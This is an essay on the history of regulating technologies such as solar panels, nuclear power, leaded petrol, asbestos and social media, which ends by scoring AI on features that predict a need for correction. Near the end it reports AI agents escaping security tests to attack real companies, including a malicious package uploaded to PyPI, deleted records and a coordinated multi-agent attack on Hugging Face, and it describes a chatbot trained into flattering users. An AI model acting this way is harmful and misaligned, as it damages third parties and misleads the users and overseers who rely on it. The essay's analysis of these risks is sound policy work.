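Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but for years the cells were too expensive for almost anything except satellites. After the 1973 oil crisis, the American and Japanese governments paid for research into cheaper cells. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994, at first covering about half the cost. In 2000 Germany required electricity networks to buy solar power at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households paid for electricity, and guaranteed the price for twenty years.

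Chinese companies grew by supplying this foreign demand. According to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, local governments supported what was mainly an export industry until the financial crisis. Beijing created a large home market only after European governments cut their subsidies. By 2023 China was installing about as many panels as the rest of the world combined.

The price of panels fell from around $100 per watt in 1975 to about 25 cents in recent years, after inflation. To find out why, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, split the cost of making a panel into parts. In simplified form:

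cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × share of panels without faults)

Between 1980 and 2012, the cost of solar panels fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt. The share of sunlight that panels converted into electricity rose from 8% to 15.2%, which by itself would nearly halve the cost per watt. A typical factory's output grew from about 17,000 panels a year to more than 3 million. In one model, factory costs per panel are proportional to output raised to the power of −0.27, so this growth alone cut them by about three quarters.

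They then assigned each improvement to a broader cause. Research accounted for 59% of the fall in cost, larger scale for 22% and practice on the production line for 7%. Most of the rest came from cheaper silicon. Solar companies got it from the chip industry, which had benefited from early government purchases. They credited policies that expanded the market with about 60% of the fall. That figure includes all the savings from scale and practice and half the savings from research, because they assumed private companies did half the research. If private research had no effect, the share is about a third.

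The 60% also assumes that companies would have achieved none of these savings without the policies. That probably gives the policies too much credit, because some customers, such as the owners of remote telephone relays, would have bought panels anyway. But the figure excludes government research, and including it raises the share credited to policy to as much as 88%.

*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) had a better comparison, because only some Chinese cities subsidised solar companies. The researchers found 78 subsidies in 43 of 358 cities and compared these cities with others where the industry had been growing similarly. Subsidies raised solar patenting by 64%. A subsidised city might have taken business from its neighbours, so the researchers also built a model of the whole country. In this model, the subsidies explained about half of the fall in solar prices,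 and each dollar spent brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, or about twice that after counting lower carbon emissions.

In the model, subsidies for innovation also appear to have been the best value. That is less certain than the rest, because every city that offered them also subsidised production. The half that these researchers credit to Chinese cities cannot be added to the 60% for market policies, because the studies cover different years and both include factories that grew partly to meet German demand.

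Solar subsidies mostly didn't require governments to predict the best design. Germany paid for solar electricity, so any manufacturer could compete to make the panels. The American government took a greater risk when it guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, which made unusual tube-shaped panels and went bankrupt in 2011 after ordinary panels became much cheaper. German consumers also paid heavily, and they got relatively little electricity for the money because Germany is cloudy. Much of the benefit went to people elsewhere who later bought cheap panels, so private investors were unlikely to pay for the expensive early years.

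### Did regulation ruin nuclear power?

Solar panels became cheaper as the world built more of them, while American nuclear plants became more expensive. Reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, which mainly studies the future of AI. Regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction.

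In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa blames safety oversight for a tenfold increase in the cost of building American nuclear plants. That is practically the whole increase, and he gives no calculation to support the claim. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues published a better estimate in *Joule* in 2020. They found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that.

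American utilities also lost interest in reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for the industry's decline. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine more, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast.

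The effects of regulation and interest rates are hard to separate, because delay costs more when borrowing is expensive. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion before interest, the owner spends the money in equal amounts at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 10%. If construction takes five years, interest adds about $220 million. If rule changes extend construction to twelve years, interest adds about $780 million. The rules and the interest rate together caused the extra $560 million, so dividing it between them is partly arbitrary.

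Comparisons with other countries suggest that high nuclear costs are avoidable. AI Impacts puts South Korean construction costs at a quarter of American ones, and France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. But costs have risen since 1970 in most countries, including some whose governments strongly supported nuclear power. South Korea also had a scandal over counterfeit reactor parts in 2013, so some of its savings are not worth copying.

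Critics particularly object to how American regulators have treated low doses of radiation. The regulators assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level, and require doses to be as low as reasonably achievable. This can justify spending large sums to prevent tiny exposures. Korzekwa has the impression that most scientists reject the assumption. However, a panel of the US National Academies judged in 2006 that the evidence was consistent with it, and *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) defends the radiation limits.

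The number of lives lost depends on what replaces nuclear power. AI Impacts uses estimates of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from nuclear power, 3 from gas and 25 from coal, mostly through air pollution. A fifth of American electricity is about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Producing that much from coal would cause 800 × 25 = 20,000 deaths a year, compared with about 2,400 from gas and 24 from nuclear power.

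The coal figure is probably too high for modern American plants, which have better pollution controls than the older European plants behind the estimate. Nuclear power's safety record also partly reflects strict regulation, so it doesn't show how safe loosely regulated reactors would be. But coal would still be far deadlier if both estimates were off by a factor of ten. Governments made nuclear operators pay to prevent small risks, while coal plants paid for little of the damage from their smoke. Tighter limits on coal would have saved lives directly and made nuclear power more competitive without relaxing its safety rules.

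Germany's decision to close working reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident is easier to judge, because the plants already existed and construction costs no longer mattered. AI Impacts cites an estimate by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha that closing about half of them caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. It also cost $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage, while the lower accident risk and reduced waste were worth only $0.2 billion. People may reasonably put a higher value on avoiding a disaster, but that value would have to be many times higher to justify closing these reactors before the coal plants.

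### How valuable technologies were held back

In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts examines two other technologies that it thinks people resisted despite strong reasons to use them. One is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The other is the human challenge trial, in which researchers test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. AI Impacts values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and estimates that not using challenge trials against COVID-19 led to the loss of 100,000 to 1 million lives.

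These are rough guesses. Korzekwa writes only that challenge trials might have saved "many thousands of lives" by speeding up vaccines by more than a month. The benefits of geoengineering are even less certain, because nobody has tried it on a large scale and it could change rainfall in ways that harm some countries.

How people held these technologies back is better documented. Scientists discouraged research on geoengineering for decades. By Korzekwa's account, the editor of a major climate journal then broke the taboo. The number of papers grew more than twentyfold in the next two years. Opponents of experiments still argue that geoengineering is unproven, but finding out whether it works would require experiments. Similarly, companies that built fewer nuclear reactors had less opportunity to learn how to build them cheaply.

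Challenge trials depended largely on the ethics boards that approve medical research. Like the officials who approve drugs, a board gets far more blame for a volunteer's death than for a vaccine that arrives a month late. Abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, also made the public justifiably suspicious of experiments on people.

Korzekwa mainly questions whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue these technologies. An earlier vaccine would have saved lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. A company that cooled the planet couldn't charge everyone who benefited. Companies might not have supplied either technology even if nobody had objected. Nuclear power is a clearer example of restraint, because utilities can sell the electricity.

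### How often do regulators act on false alarms?

Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples of governments banning or restricting harmless things, mostly from critics of regulation, and checked each against scientific reviews. They found four false alarms, which they defined as cases where regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose it.

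| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists still disagreed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Swine flu was the most expensive of the four. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one died. Some scientists believed that severe flu returned every eleven years, others that old strains came back after about sixty, and both theories implied an epidemic soon. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." Officials dismissed the option of stockpiling the vaccine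 until the disease spread. The programme stopped after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease, when about 40 million people had been vaccinated. The epidemic never came. The vaccinations cost more than $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost about as much.

In the second case, the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the process that caused the cancer doesn't occur in people. The third case was food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 after worrying results in animals, and approved no further uses until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In the fourth case, officials had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because they expected a fungus called southern corn leaf blight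 to destroy much of the harvest, as it had the year before, but the fungus did much less damage.

Only saccharin and food irradiation involved restrictions on a technology. The other two cases were preparations for natural threats, and the maize case hardly fits the definition because the fungus did return. Hansen and Tickner also acknowledge that Ford's decision looked reasonable at the time. A precaution can be reasonable when it is taken and still turn out to be unnecessary.

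The study is good evidence that these critics exaggerated. They presumably chose examples they found convincing, yet nearly a third involved real dangers, including acid rain and global warming. But the list is not a representative sample of regulations, so four out of 88 isn't the rate at which regulators make mistakes.

The number is also low because it leaves out disputed cases. Proving that something is harmless is much harder than failing to find harm, so a needless rule can stay in the disputed category for decades. If all 32 disputed cases turned out to be needless regulation, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. That assumption is extreme, but some of the disputes have shifted toward the critics of regulation. Genetically modified organisms are among the 32, and in 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that foods from existing modified crops were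 less safe to eat than others.

Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms tend to do less damage than ignored warnings, partly because governments can correct them quickly. The swine flu case supports the point about speed, since the programme ended within a year, but the other technology cases don't. Saccharin carried its warning until 2000, and new approvals for irradiation took more than a decade. Still, these delays probably did only modest harm, because consumers had other sweeteners and other ways to keep food clean.

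Delay can do much more harm when people have no good substitute, but it rarely appears on lists like this one, because critics collect public scares and a patient's death while waiting for a drug doesn't cause one. None of the 88 cases is a delay in approving a medicine. The definition is also based on whether a risk existed, not whether the response did more good than harm. Germany's reactor closures would therefore not qualify as a false alarm, however many deaths they caused, because reactors can melt down.

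## Which features predicted the need for correction

If people could tell early which technologies would need correcting, regulators would less often act too late, which can leave people breathing lead, or act needlessly, which can keep a good medicine from patients. The table scores the main cases on the seven features. A plus means the feature favours a good outcome by default, a minus means it suggests a need for steering, and ± means it is mixed. "Electronics" covers devices only while somebody owns them, and "cars" covers only safety in a crash.

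| | Who bears the harm | Can buyers see it? | Time to appear | Can it be undone? | Who must agree | Substitute, and who profits | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | + The owner | + Faults show in use | + Days to years | + Return or replace it | + Buyer and shop | + Rival brands | + Thousands of owners |
| Boilers | − Mostly workers | − Corrosion is inside | ± Slow wear, sudden blast | ± Boilers yes, deaths no | + Owner and insurer | + Makers sell better boilers | + Inspectors can study wreckage |
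| Medicines | ± Patients and unborn children | − Many recover anyway | ± Days to decades | ± Sales stop, injuries stay | + One national regulator | ± Rival drugs, for some illnesses | − Makers run the tests |
| Cars | ± Occupants and pedestrians | − Not on a test drive | + At once, in a crash | ± Only new cars improve | + One government, few makers | ± Same makers, at extra cost | ± Public deaths, private tests |
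| Leaded petrol | − Anyone near traffic | − No obvious symptoms | − Years | − Lasting brain damage | + One government | − Ethanol, which GM couldn't control | − Ethyl and GM |
| CFCs | − Everyone | − Nothing shows at home | − Decades | − Gases last 50 years or more | − Most governments | + CFC makers themselves | + Anyone with instruments |
| Antibiotics | − Mostly future patients | − The cure looks the same | ± Years | − Resistance often stays | − Millions of prescribers | − No full substitute | ± Public but patchy laboratories |

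Buyers couldn't see the danger in any of the six cases that needed correction, but they could see most faults in electronics. Electronics is the only case that didn't need correction, though, so any other feature that sets it apart, such as its microchips, would predict which cases needed correction just as well.

Comparing two effects of the same product gives better evidence. Electronics firms improved the picture on a television, which the buyer sees, and neglected the toxic metals in a discarded set, which harm strangers. Car makers competed on comfort and acceleration for decades while selling steering columns that crushed drivers' chests. Refiners stopped engine knock, which drivers could hear, with an additive that poisoned people near the road. The firms, customers and laws were the same within each pair, so they can't explain why one effect improved and the other didn't. The effects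 differed in who bore the harm and whether buyers could see it.

Those two features also called for different remedies. When the harm fell mainly on buyers, as with medicines and car crashes, testing and better information brought much of the improvement. Information would not have been enough for leaded petrol, because even well-informed drivers saved money by using it. Boilers fall in between, because explosions hurt workers but also wrecked the owner's insured property.

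Whether a technology's harm could be undone had less effect on whether it needed correction than on how bad it was to correct it late. This is also one of the easier features to check in advance. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* points out that chemists knew from the start how long CFCs and PCBs (oily chemicals once common in electrical equipment) would last in the environment. So even without predicting the ozone hole, people could have known that any problem with CFCs would take many years to go away.

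### Bad scores without harm

A technology can score badly on these features and still be harmless. In simplified form:

chance that correction is needed = chance of serious harm × chance that the default would leave it in place

Most of the features concern how easily a harm could go unnoticed. Mobile phones score nearly as badly as leaded petrol because users can't see radio waves, a brain tumour might take decades to appear, and the industry paid for some of the research. But in a 2024 review for the World Health Organization, Ken Karipidis and colleagues concluded with moderate certainty that using mobile phones does not raise the risk of brain cancer. A bad score is therefore a good reason to pay for independent research, but it isn't evidence of harm.

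### How long correction took

The next table shows how many years passed between the first credible warning and the first action that clearly reduced the harm or was binding on the main producers. A warning counts as credible if an expert or official body gave a specific reason for concern, even without proof.

| Case | First credible warning | Effective action | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested medicines, US | 1937: a liquid sulfa drug kills more than 100 people | 1938: makers must submit safety evidence | 1 |
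| CFCs | 1974: Molina and Rowland's paper | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| Car crashes, US | 1942: Hugh DeHaven shows how design affects survival in falls | 1968: first federal standards | 26 |
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1824: a fatal explosion prompts an inquiry in Congress | 1852: inspection law with real tests | 28 |
| Antibiotics in feed, Europe | 1969: Swann report | 2006: last growth promoters banned | 37 |
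| Leaded petrol, US | 1922: Mansfield Clark's letter | 1975: most new cars need unleaded | 53 |
| Electronic waste | 2002: campaigners document toxic scrapyards in China | None worldwide | 24 so far |

These figures depend heavily on the choice of dates. CFCs took only 4 years if the American ban on most spray cans counts as effective action. Leaded petrol took 10 years if we count from Clair Patterson's measurements in 1965, but the same stricter standard would count CFCs from the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, which gives 2 years, so lead was slower either way.

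The number of actors who had to agree was a poor predictor of how quickly a problem was corrected. America took half a century to deal with leaded petrol, although any government could have acted alone. CFCs took 13 years, even though they needed a treaty among most of the world's governments. Better predictors were who controlled the evidence and whether manufacturers could profit from a substitute. Ethyl and GM controlled the research on lead and had no equally profitable replacement, whereas independent scientists studied the ozone layer and CFC makers could sell the substitutes.

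Medicines don't fit this pattern. Their makers held most of the evidence, yet Congress acted within a year, probably because more than 100 sudden deaths from one product could be explained without laboratory work. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes similar cases involving the hormone drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. In each case, four to seven people with a very rare cancer or, for DBCP, damaged sperm production were enough to bring prompt regulation.

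The DES case suggests that the distinctiveness of the harm matters more than the quality of the evidence. Doctors gave DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Trials in 1953 showed that it didn't work for certain groups of mothers, but companies kept selling it. Regulators acted only about twenty years later, when some of the women's daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer. The seven features should probably include whether victims can be told apart from other sick people, which none of them directly covers. Lead's victims were hard to identify because a child who has lost five IQ points looks like any other child.

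### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered a general explanation for why correction comes late in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, factories, equipment, habits and jobs depend on the technology, so changing it is expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes this as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that researchers cite the idea far more often than they engage with it in depth.

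CFCs fit the first half of the dilemma, since companies had sold them for more than forty years before Molina and Rowland explained the danger. They fit the second half less well because they turned out to be fairly easy to replace. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) examined what the world could have done in 1975 with substitutes that already existed or soon followed. Cosmetic and household sprays used about 58% of CFCs in 1976, and North America had eliminated nearly all of that use by 1978. Ten years later, after only a year of research, Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced a cleaning fluid made from plant compounds that could replace half the use of one CFC.

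Waiting did make the politics harder. Developing countries accounted for less than 5% of CFC use in the mid-1970s, so a treaty then could have had much less trouble with countries like China and India. Willi and colleagues don't blame governments for waiting, since the science was uncertain and nobody could have credibly estimated the cost. But industry found solutions quickly once it had a reason to look, which suggests that a technology can seem locked in when people have made little effort to replace it.

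The need to correct leaded petrol was foreseeable early. Experts warned about it before the first sale and again in 1925, while Ethyl had suspended sales. Few engines depended on the additive yet, so stopping then would have been easier than stopping later. Penicillin is similar, since Fleming warned about resistance in 1945, the year American pharmacies began to sell the drug.

A defender of Collingridge could reply that officials in 1925 had a warning about lead, not knowledge. Their fear was plausible, but they had no clear cases of poisoning among the public and no way to know that this fear was better founded than others of the time. That reply is fair, and it leaves a weaker form of the dilemma, in which people often have grounds for suspicion long before they have proof. But suspicion was enough to justify paying for independent research on lead, and the government left the research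 to the industry.

Lock-in also affects what companies are willing to admit. Tee Guidotti, whose views appear in *More or less precaution?*, thinks firms quickly commit themselves to defending a product out of "fear, denial and risk of loss". Each year of sales adds people who could sue, so admitting the harm becomes more expensive even if the factory could switch products easily. He suggests forgiving some past liability to make it easier for companies to change course. That might bring earlier admissions, but it would also reduce victims' compensation and reward firms for waiting.

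### The "Late lessons" reports

Much of the evidence on early warnings comes from two collections of case studies by the European Environment Agency. The first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), covers 14 well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough for governments' responses to be judged. The editors asked each contributor when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, what this cost or saved, and what others could learn from it. A second volume in 2013 brought the total to 34 cases, including leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and mercury.

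The first volume yielded twelve lessons for regulators. They should prepare for effects that nobody has thought of, monitor health and the environment for decades, look for blind spots in the science, and get different disciplines to talk to each other. They should check how people really use a product, examine its claimed benefits as closely as its risks, and compare it with alternatives. They should listen to workers and local residents, consider the values of different groups, stay independent of the industries they regulate, and remove obstacles inside their own institutions. They should also act on reasonable grounds for concern rather than keep waiting for more research.

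This is mostly sensible advice about how to investigate a technology, but it gives little help in deciding which technologies to investigate. The advice about alternatives comes closest to doing that. *Twelve late lessons* argues that asbestos, CFCs and PCBs did so much damage partly because each had a near-monopoly on its uses. With several competing products, an unexpected harm from one of them would have affected fewer people.

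The preface to the 2001 volume says a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information, and the leaded petrol case supports this. But the collection can't show how often ignorance is the main obstacle, because the editors asked for a credible warning in every case. It also can't show how often warnings turn out to be right, because a warning about something harmless would not have become a chapter.

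The editors knew about this problem. All 14 of the original cases were hazards that governments had wrongly treated as harmless. The European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to suggest cases of the opposite mistake. It also discussed a list of about 25 from an American publication, but the people who had recommended the list would not put forward the strongest half dozen cases. The second volume added the study that found four false alarms among 88 claims. Only five of the 34 cases in the two volumes describe precautionary action, such as France's early ban on a toxic paint for boats.

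Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had helped discover the ozone hole. Some of the advisers who helped choose topics for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) belonged to an academy of scientists co-founded by Irving Selikoff, a leading asbestos researcher. The agency was open about its authors' involvement. People like Farman knew their subjects very well, but they were also unlikely to conclude that their warnings had mattered little.

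Some invented numbers show why a collection of failures can mislead. Suppose 100 technologies out of 1,000 do serious harm. Slow-acting effects are present in 80 of the harmful ones and in 270 of the 900 harmless ones. Someone who studies only the failures finds slow effects in 80% of them and concludes that slowness is a strong warning sign. But among all the technologies with slow effects:

share that are harmful = 80 ÷ (80 + 270) ≈ 23%

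That 23% is more than double the overall rate of 10%, so the sign is useful, but more than three quarters of the technologies that have it are harmless. A researcher can't calculate the 23% without studying the 270 harmless ones, and hardly anyone writes histories of products that caused no trouble.

### Asbestos

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, had almost all the features that predict a need for correction. Its dust harmed workers, their families and people living near factories. Buyers couldn't see the danger. Lung cancer took 20 to 25 years to appear, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, took about 40. Companies also controlled much of the evidence. When the epidemiologist Richard Doll found in 1955 that long-term workers at one British factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, the directors tried to stop him publishing. The same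 features also predict that correction would come late.

Action on asbestos came very late. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* dates the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported injuries from the dust. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said that all nine people he had started work with were dead, but nobody checked the claim. Britain regulated dust in parts of the industry in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions by 1968, and its complete ban took effect in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. Any government could have banned asbestos on its own, so this is another case in which having few parties to persuade didn't bring quick action.

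Slow diseases also gave the industry an excuse. Factories kept reducing dust, so whenever researchers showed that workers were ill, managers could blame earlier, dustier conditions. It would take another 20 to 40 years to find out whether the new conditions were safe. Meanwhile, factories kept exposing new workers. Suppose an industry exposes 1,000 new workers a year, and one in ten becomes ill after 30 years. When the first case appears, 30,000 people have been exposed, and about 3,000 of them will become ill even if every factory closes that day.

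Insurers could have corrected the asbestos problem, as they had with boilers. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, but insurers later became less cautious, and asbestos claims helped bring Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the 1990s. An insurer learns within a year whether it has priced boiler coverage correctly, but the people who wrote the policies covering asbestos had usually retired before the claims arrived.

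Asbestos is an easy test for a list of warning signs, though, because it is probably the best-known case of late action and anyone who draws up such a list is likely to have it in mind.

### Container shipping

The shipping container is a better test because people rarely discuss it as a hazard. In April 1956 the American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean shipped 58 containers from Newark to Houston. Marc Levinson reports in *The Box* (2006) that loading loose cargo then cost nearly $6 a ton, compared with about 16 cents a ton for McLean's ship. Customers could see the saving on their bills, find any damage when they opened the container, and change carriers. Judging by those features, containers should have turned out well by default.

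Shipping containers mostly turned out well by default, although ports, railways, truckers and shipping lines all needed boxes of the same size, and standards committees spent much of the 1960s arguing about it. The committees were trying to make the technology more useful, not to remove a harm, so needing many parties to agree isn't in itself a sign of danger. Many dockers lost their jobs, and unions in several American ports won compensation for it. This report doesn't count that loss as harm to third parties because it came with lower prices for customers.

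The prediction looks worse if "container shipping" includes the ships. They burned heavy fuel full of sulphur, and their smoke harmed people on shore who were neither buying nor selling freight. Mikhail Sofiev and colleagues estimated in *Nature Communications* in 2018 that pollution from all shipping would cause about 400,000 early deaths a year without cleaner fuel. In 2020 an international rule cut the sulphur limit from 3.5% to 0.5%. Scoring the fuel separately would have predicted the need for this rule, and there is a reason to separate it, since ships burned such fuel long before containers existed and oil tankers burned it too. But the result then depends on where one draws the boundary of the technology, and someone who already knows the outcome can choose the boundary that gives the result they want.

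### Social media

Social media's scores are mixed to bad. Advertisers pay for the service, while the possible harms fall on users, many of them children. Users notice a wasted evening but not a gradual effect on sleep or mood. An adult can delete an account, but that doesn't undo any effects it had on their adolescence. The companies hold the best data, and the public learned of Facebook's internal research on teenage girls only when an employee leaked it in 2021.

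Users can also trap one another into using a product. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students about giving up TikTok for four weeks. The average student wanted to be paid $59 to stop alone but would have paid $28 for everyone at the university to stop together. These answers suggest that some people use the app mainly because others do. If so, leaving is a collective action problem, and high use isn't good evidence that the app benefits its users.

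The features suggest that ordinary competition won't fix any serious harm from social media, but they don't show how serious the harm is. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found that their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. These averages could hide serious harm to a minority, and neither study tested what happens when a whole school or country changes its habits.

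Governments have begun to act without waiting for agreement. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That figure measures compliance, not whether children are better off, and some children had more than one account. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a minimum age of 15.

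American juries have also ruled against social media companies. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for misleading the public about child safety. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since childhood. The companies said they would appeal. Lawsuits can also weaken a company's control of the evidence by forcing it to hand over internal documents, as asbestos lawsuits did.

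Social media can't yet count as evidence for or against the features. Australia acted four years after the Facebook leak, faster than social media's scores would lead us to expect. But if the age limits do no good, acting quickly will have been a mistake, and social media could one day be counted among the false alarms.

### What a proper test would need

The scores in the first table come from people who know how each technology turned out. In 1930 a careful judge would have scored CFCs well on who bears the harm, because nobody knew of any, and would have praised them for replacing poisonous gases. The judge could still have known that CFCs were long-lasting and would spread everywhere. So only some of the features can be judged before somebody has found the harm.

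The features also tend to occur together. A harm that takes decades to appear is harder for buyers to see, and a harm that buyers can't see is easier for a seller to hide. Adding up the minuses would count the same problem three times, so seven minuses are much weaker evidence than seven independent warnings would be. There are also too few cases to work out how much each feature adds.

A fair test would start with technologies that nobody had chosen for their outcomes, such as a random sample from trade catalogues or patent records of the 1950s, so that it included forgotten products that went well. Researchers would first define what each technology covers, such as whether a shipping container includes the ship, so that nobody could decide this later. One group would score the features using only documents from the first few years of sale. A second group, without seeing those scores, would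 judge whether the technology later needed correction. Cases still waiting for action, such as electronic waste, would stay in the sample, because dropping them would make correction look faster than it is.

A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten failures, here technologies that needed correction, for each feature tested. Testing seven features would therefore require about 70 failures. If one technology in ten needs correction, the researchers would have to study about 700 technologies.

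## Where AI falls on these features

Nobody knows yet how AI will turn out, so hindsight can't influence its scores as it may have for leaded petrol and CFCs. But AI has the same boundary problem as container shipping. Driverless taxis, chatbots that help with homework and programs that search for weaknesses in computer networks all count as AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) treats AI as a group of related systems and technical knowledge, so it makes sense to score its uses separately where they differ.

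### Who gains and who gets hurt

Most of the measured gains from generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, go to its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated an average value of $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. The yearly total is:

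$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

One forecast put worldwide consumer spending on generative AI tools at $14.2 billion in 2025. Even if Americans had paid all of it, users would have kept about 92% of the combined value. A similar calculation by Collis gave 93% for 2024. This looks a lot like consumer electronics, where buyers also kept most of the gain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the total value at $183 billion by July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

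Users' answers varied widely around the average. Half would have given up AI for a month for $11.48 or less, while 12% refused even $500. People may also refuse money more readily in a survey than they would if the offer were real. Nearly half of the users used AI for work, and some of its value to them may come from keeping up with colleagues who also have it. Like the students with TikTok, they might accept much less money to give it up if their colleagues did too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out effects on third parties, so their total is an estimate of what users gain, not of what AI is worth to society.

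In 2026, several AI models harmed companies that had bought nothing from the models' developers. All of these cases happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four such incidents between July and September. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the company running the tests had left the connection open by mistake.

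In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The same testing company, Irregular, was involved when a Meta model broke into another firm (CTV News) and when Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems (Willison, 2026).

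The largest case involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July, its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

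So far, the damage from these incidents seems small next to $172 billion a year. The victims were companies with lawyers, and the logs show who was responsible, so ordinary liability law is more likely to work here than it was with exhaust fumes. But liability covers losses only up to what the developer can pay, and the losses from an attack by similar agents on a hospital or a power grid could exceed that. Victims also can't sue over an intrusion they never discover. Everyday chatbots therefore score fairly well on who bears the harm, and autonomous agents score badly.

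### What buyers can judge

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users. People posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and endorsing dangerous decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. Few corrections come this quickly, and competition probably helped, because annoyed users can easily switch to another chatbot.

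OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is less reassuring. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Before the release, a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI trusted the trial. People noticed the flattery because it was so crude, and a milder version might have kept its good ratings for years.

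The problem is more general than flattery. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. In simplified form:

score = real help + anything else that pleases the grader

Suppose an honest answer provides 8 points of help, while a flattering one provides 6 points of help and 3 of flattery. Training favours the flattering answer, 9 to 8, although it is less helpful. If users can tell only how satisfied they feel, their ratings will favour it too.

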